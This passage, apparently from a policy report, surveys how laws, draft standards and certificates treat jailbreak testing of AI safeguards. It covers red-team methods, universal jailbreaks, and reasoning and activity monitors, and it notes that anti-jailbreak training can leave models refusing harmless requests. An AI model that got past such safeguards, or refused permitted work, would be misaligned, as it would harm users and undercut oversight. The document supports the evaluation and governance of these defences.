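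MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* recommends that organisations set a target, add safeguards and repeat the test to see whether the safeguards worked. The MLCommons benchmark records the judge's version, because a new judge could change the score even if the model stayed the same.

A known minimum is also useful when developers train for it. If they trained against all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks until none worked, a pass would be little evidence of how a model handles new attacks, but the old ones would no longer work for people who copied them. Meeting this minimum would not have been trivial in July 2026, when Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have failed. A failure also becomes more informative as a suite ages, because the developer has had longer to prepare.

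Training a model to meet a required minimum can make it less useful, as Anthropic's fix for the Amazon jailbreak did. A developer who had to stop 1,500 known attacks might block many more harmless requests. The required minimum should therefore include harmless requests that the model has to answer, and testers should replace those regularly too, or developers could train on them.

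## Standards, laws and certificates: what a pass is used to claim

None of the main laws and official standards on AI testing sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. They require or recommend that developers test their safeguards and report on the results, and most let each developer choose the attacks and decide how much failure is acceptable. Complying with them therefore doesn't show that a model has reached any particular level of security.

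### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act does not specify which protocols to use, but developers can follow a Code of Practice for practical detail. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that Article 55 covers.

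Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that those who follow the Code comply with the Act. Strictly, the Act grants that presumption only to developers who follow harmonised European standards, and it lets developers rely on the Code until those standards exist.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A developer might show this by using large samples, keeping test items out of the training data and reporting how often human labellers agree. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

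Developers must also test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The more a developer relies on a safeguard when judging a risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests must be. The techniques must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must also match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Replaying old published jailbreaks would probably not satisfy these rules, because much stronger adaptive attacks now exist.

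The Code also requires that testers have enough time (20 business days is given as appropriate for most evaluations) and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Developers must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified. Developers may not store or analyse these evaluators' prompts without permission, which should help the evaluators keep their test items private.

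The Code sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of expert hours. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code describes outsiders who might steal a model's weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it has no equivalent description of the people who might jailbreak a model. Two developers can therefore test against attackers of very different ability and both comply.

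Developers must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets, so outsiders probably cannot compare the results.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as the European Commission explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussion with the developer and use these powers only if that isn't enough. It could in principle use its access to run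 the same jailbreak test on several developers' models, but the Code doesn't commit it to doing so.

State laws in the US rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, review their safeguards and use outside evaluators. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't prescribe specific attacks or set a pass mark. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer who exaggerates what a test showed could be breaking the law.

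From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework could discover that it skipped a test, but might not discover that a test it ran was too easy.

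### Guidance and standards still in draft

US federal guidance is voluntary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a second public draft and includes practical advice on how to red-team safeguards. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

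The draft recommends giving the red team a defined task, a measure of success, and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. It advises developers to compare the team's skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker. If the attacker would have more, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or an easier task. It also recommends a margin of safety, because attackers may find new ways round the safeguards after release. It does not specify how large the margin should be or what result would be good enough, and the institute acknowledges that the recommended practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

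CAISI has since turned to benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. An international network of government AI institutes published its own evaluation practices in July, but these exclude red-teaming, even simple automated tests of refusals, and do not cover how to interpret results (NAAIMES, 2026).

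The international standard on red-teaming is at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025), numbered 42119-7, is meant to cover terminology, planning, execution and reporting for every type of AI system. ISO and IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. In August 2026, the German standards body's listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still showed it only as an approved work item. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, will set out requirements and guidance for assessing systems that generate text, including by red-teaming.

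A European security standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires security testing before release and encourages the use of independent testers, according to *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such testing.

| Document | Status | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adversarial testing, protocol not named | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Rules on quality, access and outside evaluators | Developer's own |
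| California SB 53 | Binding | Developer's own, published | Developer's own |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Developer's own, published | None common to all developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | None common to all developers |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Advice on red-teaming | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Advice on automated benchmarks | None |
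| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | In preparation | Guidance on red-teaming | None in its stated scope |

### Four claims a certificate might make

The word "certified" can stand for claims that need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The developer followed a process | Records of each step, which an independent auditor has checked |
| The system passed a named test on a date | Exact versions of the test and system, the settings, the judge's error rates and the results of every run |
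| The system met a minimum | A public definition of the minimum, and enough testing to support the claim that the system reaches it |
| The system is safe | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step |

A developer can truthfully claim to have red-teamed a model that anyone can jailbreak. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied exposed problems, yet each developer could truthfully have made this claim.

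The second claim needs the results of every run because a developer can repeat a test until the system passes. Suppose a system's answers vary enough that it has a one-in-five chance of passing each run. Its chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A certificate that mentioned only the successful run would be accurate but very misleading. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance, or the developer should have to disclose all of them.

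A claim that a system meets a minimum standard must also remain true after updates. If a developer changes a filter a week after the test, the certificate describes a version that customers can no longer use. The certifying body could require a new test after every significant change, or run a smaller set of checks at random times during the year.

Unlike the others, the fourth claim depends on what the system can do, who wants to misuse it and how much harm would follow. A model that cannot do chemistry may be safe in that domain without safeguards. A much more capable model might be unsafe even if it passed every available jailbreak test.

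### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a proposed minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under it, a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues based the minimum on what leading developers already do, not on an estimate of how much harm would be acceptable.

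The recommended defences include filters on prompts and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Developers have described such defences publicly, and more than one already uses them. A failure therefore shows that known defences are missing or don't work as installed. Timm and colleagues write that failing the standard "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security". That is a fair description of models with dozens of universal jailbreaks, since the judges rarely raised false alarms.

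The remedy may still take time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement, beginning with Anthropic's filters in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences that July. A new developer could copy the published ideas but would have to adjust them to its own model.

The standard states that meeting it does not guarantee security. It does not cover adaptive attacks, many kinds of harm, or failures that do not involve misuse. Passing FAR.AI's test does not prove that a model meets the standard, because the test sampled 1,500 attacks, while the standard covers every easily discovered combination of the listed techniques. An accurate certificate for Claude Fable 5 would read "no universal jailbreak found in FAR.AI's test of July 2026". FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so an unchanged model could meet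 version 1.0 and fail a later version.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which step is weak.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical AI assistant:

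1. A red team attacks the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past them.
2. The developer feeds this estimate into a model of how far the extra effort would discourage misuse, and calculates the remaining risk.
3. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate and responds if the risk rises.

A much simpler invented calculation shows how the parts fit together. Let *N* be the number of people a year who would seek help with a certain kind of attack, *f* the share who would persist until they got past the safeguards, and *u* the amount by which the model's help raises each person's chance of success. Then

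extra successful attacks per year = *N* × *f* × *u*.

With *N* = 200 and *u* = 0.01, a model without safeguards (*f* = 1) would cause two extra attacks a year. If a red team needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that only 5% of these people would work that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, everyone can get past the safeguards in minutes and *f* returns to 1. If the developer takes 30 days to notice and fix it, those days add 200 × 0.95 × 0.01 × 30/365, or about 0.16 attacks, which is more than the risk for the rest of the year. If the developer fixes it within three days, the added risk is only about 0.016 attacks. A slow response could therefore undo much of the benefit of safeguards that did well in the red team's test, and a reader could not tell this from a jailbreak score alone.

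The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out five steps in a similar order. Developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, including who the attackers are, and then describe the safeguards. In the third step, they collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, including red-team results. They then plan how to reassess the safeguards after release, and finally explain why the evidence and the plan are enough.

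The numbers in a safety case can be very uncertain. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are or how long they would persist, and if 20% persisted instead of 5%, the risk before any leak would be four times as high. A safety case at least makes this assumption explicit, so others can challenge it, whereas it is implicit in the pass mark of a jailbreak test.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI developer writing its own case would be tempted to make the same assumption about its model, and would also have a commercial reason to release it. An independent reviewer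 would need access to the evidence and the authority to reject the argument.

### Crash tests, penetration tests and Common Criteria

Crash tests are the usual example of a common test that works. Testers drive different cars into the same barrier at the same speed and publish the ratings so that buyers can compare them. But an attacker, unlike a barrier, studies a language model and looks for its weakest point. The model that customers use may also change after the test, whereas a car's structure stays the same.

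Manufacturers can design for a known crash test too. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, began testing collisions that involve only the driver's-side front corner. In 2016 it repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top driver-side rating, and only one did well enough to earn the same rating. The driver-side ratings were correct, but buyers would have been wrong to assume that they applied to everyone in the car.

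A penetration test is closer to red-teaming. A company hires specialists to try to break into its computer systems, within an agreed scope and time, and report what they find. Security professionals don't treat a clean report as proof that nobody can get in. Rules for companies that handle payment cards require a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. A similar rule would make sense for AI systems that change without notice.

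With ordinary software, a tester can often trace a flaw to particular lines of code and check that a fix has removed it. A jailbreak seldom has such a precise cause, and training a model against one wording may leave others working. The incentives also differ. A company that tests its own network wants to find the weaknesses because it would suffer from a break-in. An AI developer that commissions a test to reassure customers or regulators benefits when the testers find nothing.

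Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, deals with several of these problems. Each certificate applies to a particular version of a product and refers to a document that sets out the product's security claims and the threats it is meant to resist. The certificate gives an assurance level, from 1 to 7, which shows how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. A higher level does not mean the product has stronger security features.

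Buyers can easily misread such a certificate. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at level 4 in 2002 against requirements written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Those requirements covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security, so the certificate provided little evidence that Windows 2000 could resist determined attackers on the internet. A jailbreak certificate that excluded adaptive attacks in its small print could mislead buyers in the same way.

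The scheme also depends on requirements that evaluators can state precisely, such as "only an authorised user may open a file". A requirement to give no harmful help is much harder to define, since even specialists disagree about some requests. An evaluation can also take many months, and the AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Whether common tests should be binding

The argument for binding tests starts with a point from Timm and colleagues, that a person refused by one model can try another. Excellent safeguards at two companies therefore protect the public much less if a third sells an equally capable model that is easy to jailbreak. Voluntary testing does little about a developer that chooses not to improve its safeguards, but a required minimum for every capable model would address this.

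Common tests would also help buyers. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. An official can write a named test and a required score into a contract. If the contract instead required "state-of-the-art testing", each bidder would interpret the phrase for itself, and the official would have to compare results from different tests.

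Independent tests can also check developers' claims, especially if the test questions are secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen. The programme begins with models that process images and text, and it is not a jailbreak test. But a public body could test safeguards in the same way, and officials would then have some shared evidence in a dispute like the one over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

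Critics reply that the science isn't ready. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association about NIST's draft on misuse, urged the agency to put quality before speed and to clarify where measurement science is still lacking. The association's members would bear the costs of strict rules, but NIST itself acknowledges in its second draft that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real-world conditions.

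A premature standard could write a bad method into law. Many early jailbreak studies judged responses by keyword matching, but Souly and colleagues later found that this method was a poor guide to how people rank jailbreaks. If a legislature had required it, developers would have had to keep optimising for a misleading score until the law was amended. A law could avoid some of this by requiring the current version of a test that a technical body maintains, though that body would need protection from the companies it tests.

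Other critics doubt that one test can suit every use. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, which gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October (NIST, 2026). A hospital and a bank face different risks, and each should test the product it intends to use. But if every buyer designs a separate test, nobody can use the results to compare developers. A buyer could reasonably ask for both a common test and one designed for its own use.

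The more serious objection is that a pass could give false assurance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns about the gap between benchmark scores and how reliably AI agents work in practice. A government seal would probably make people more likely to overlook such a gap. Developers might also have their red teams rehearse the official test instead of looking for new failures, since only the test would affect sales.

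These objections apply less to a rule that blocks models that fail but grants nothing to those that pass. A developer would have to fix a model with known universal jailbreaks before selling it, but could not cite a pass as evidence of safety or as a defence if somebody were harmed. Such a rule would still need a reliable judge, regular renewal and a limit on refusals of harmless requests. It would also be hard to stop salespeople from presenting a pass as an endorsement, although a ban like California's on misleading statements would help.

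Any binding test also needs people to run it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough staff to repeat developers' tests, a regulator would have to rely on the companies' own reports. Unfinished standards can also delay legal duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards and the arrangements for checking compliance were ready.
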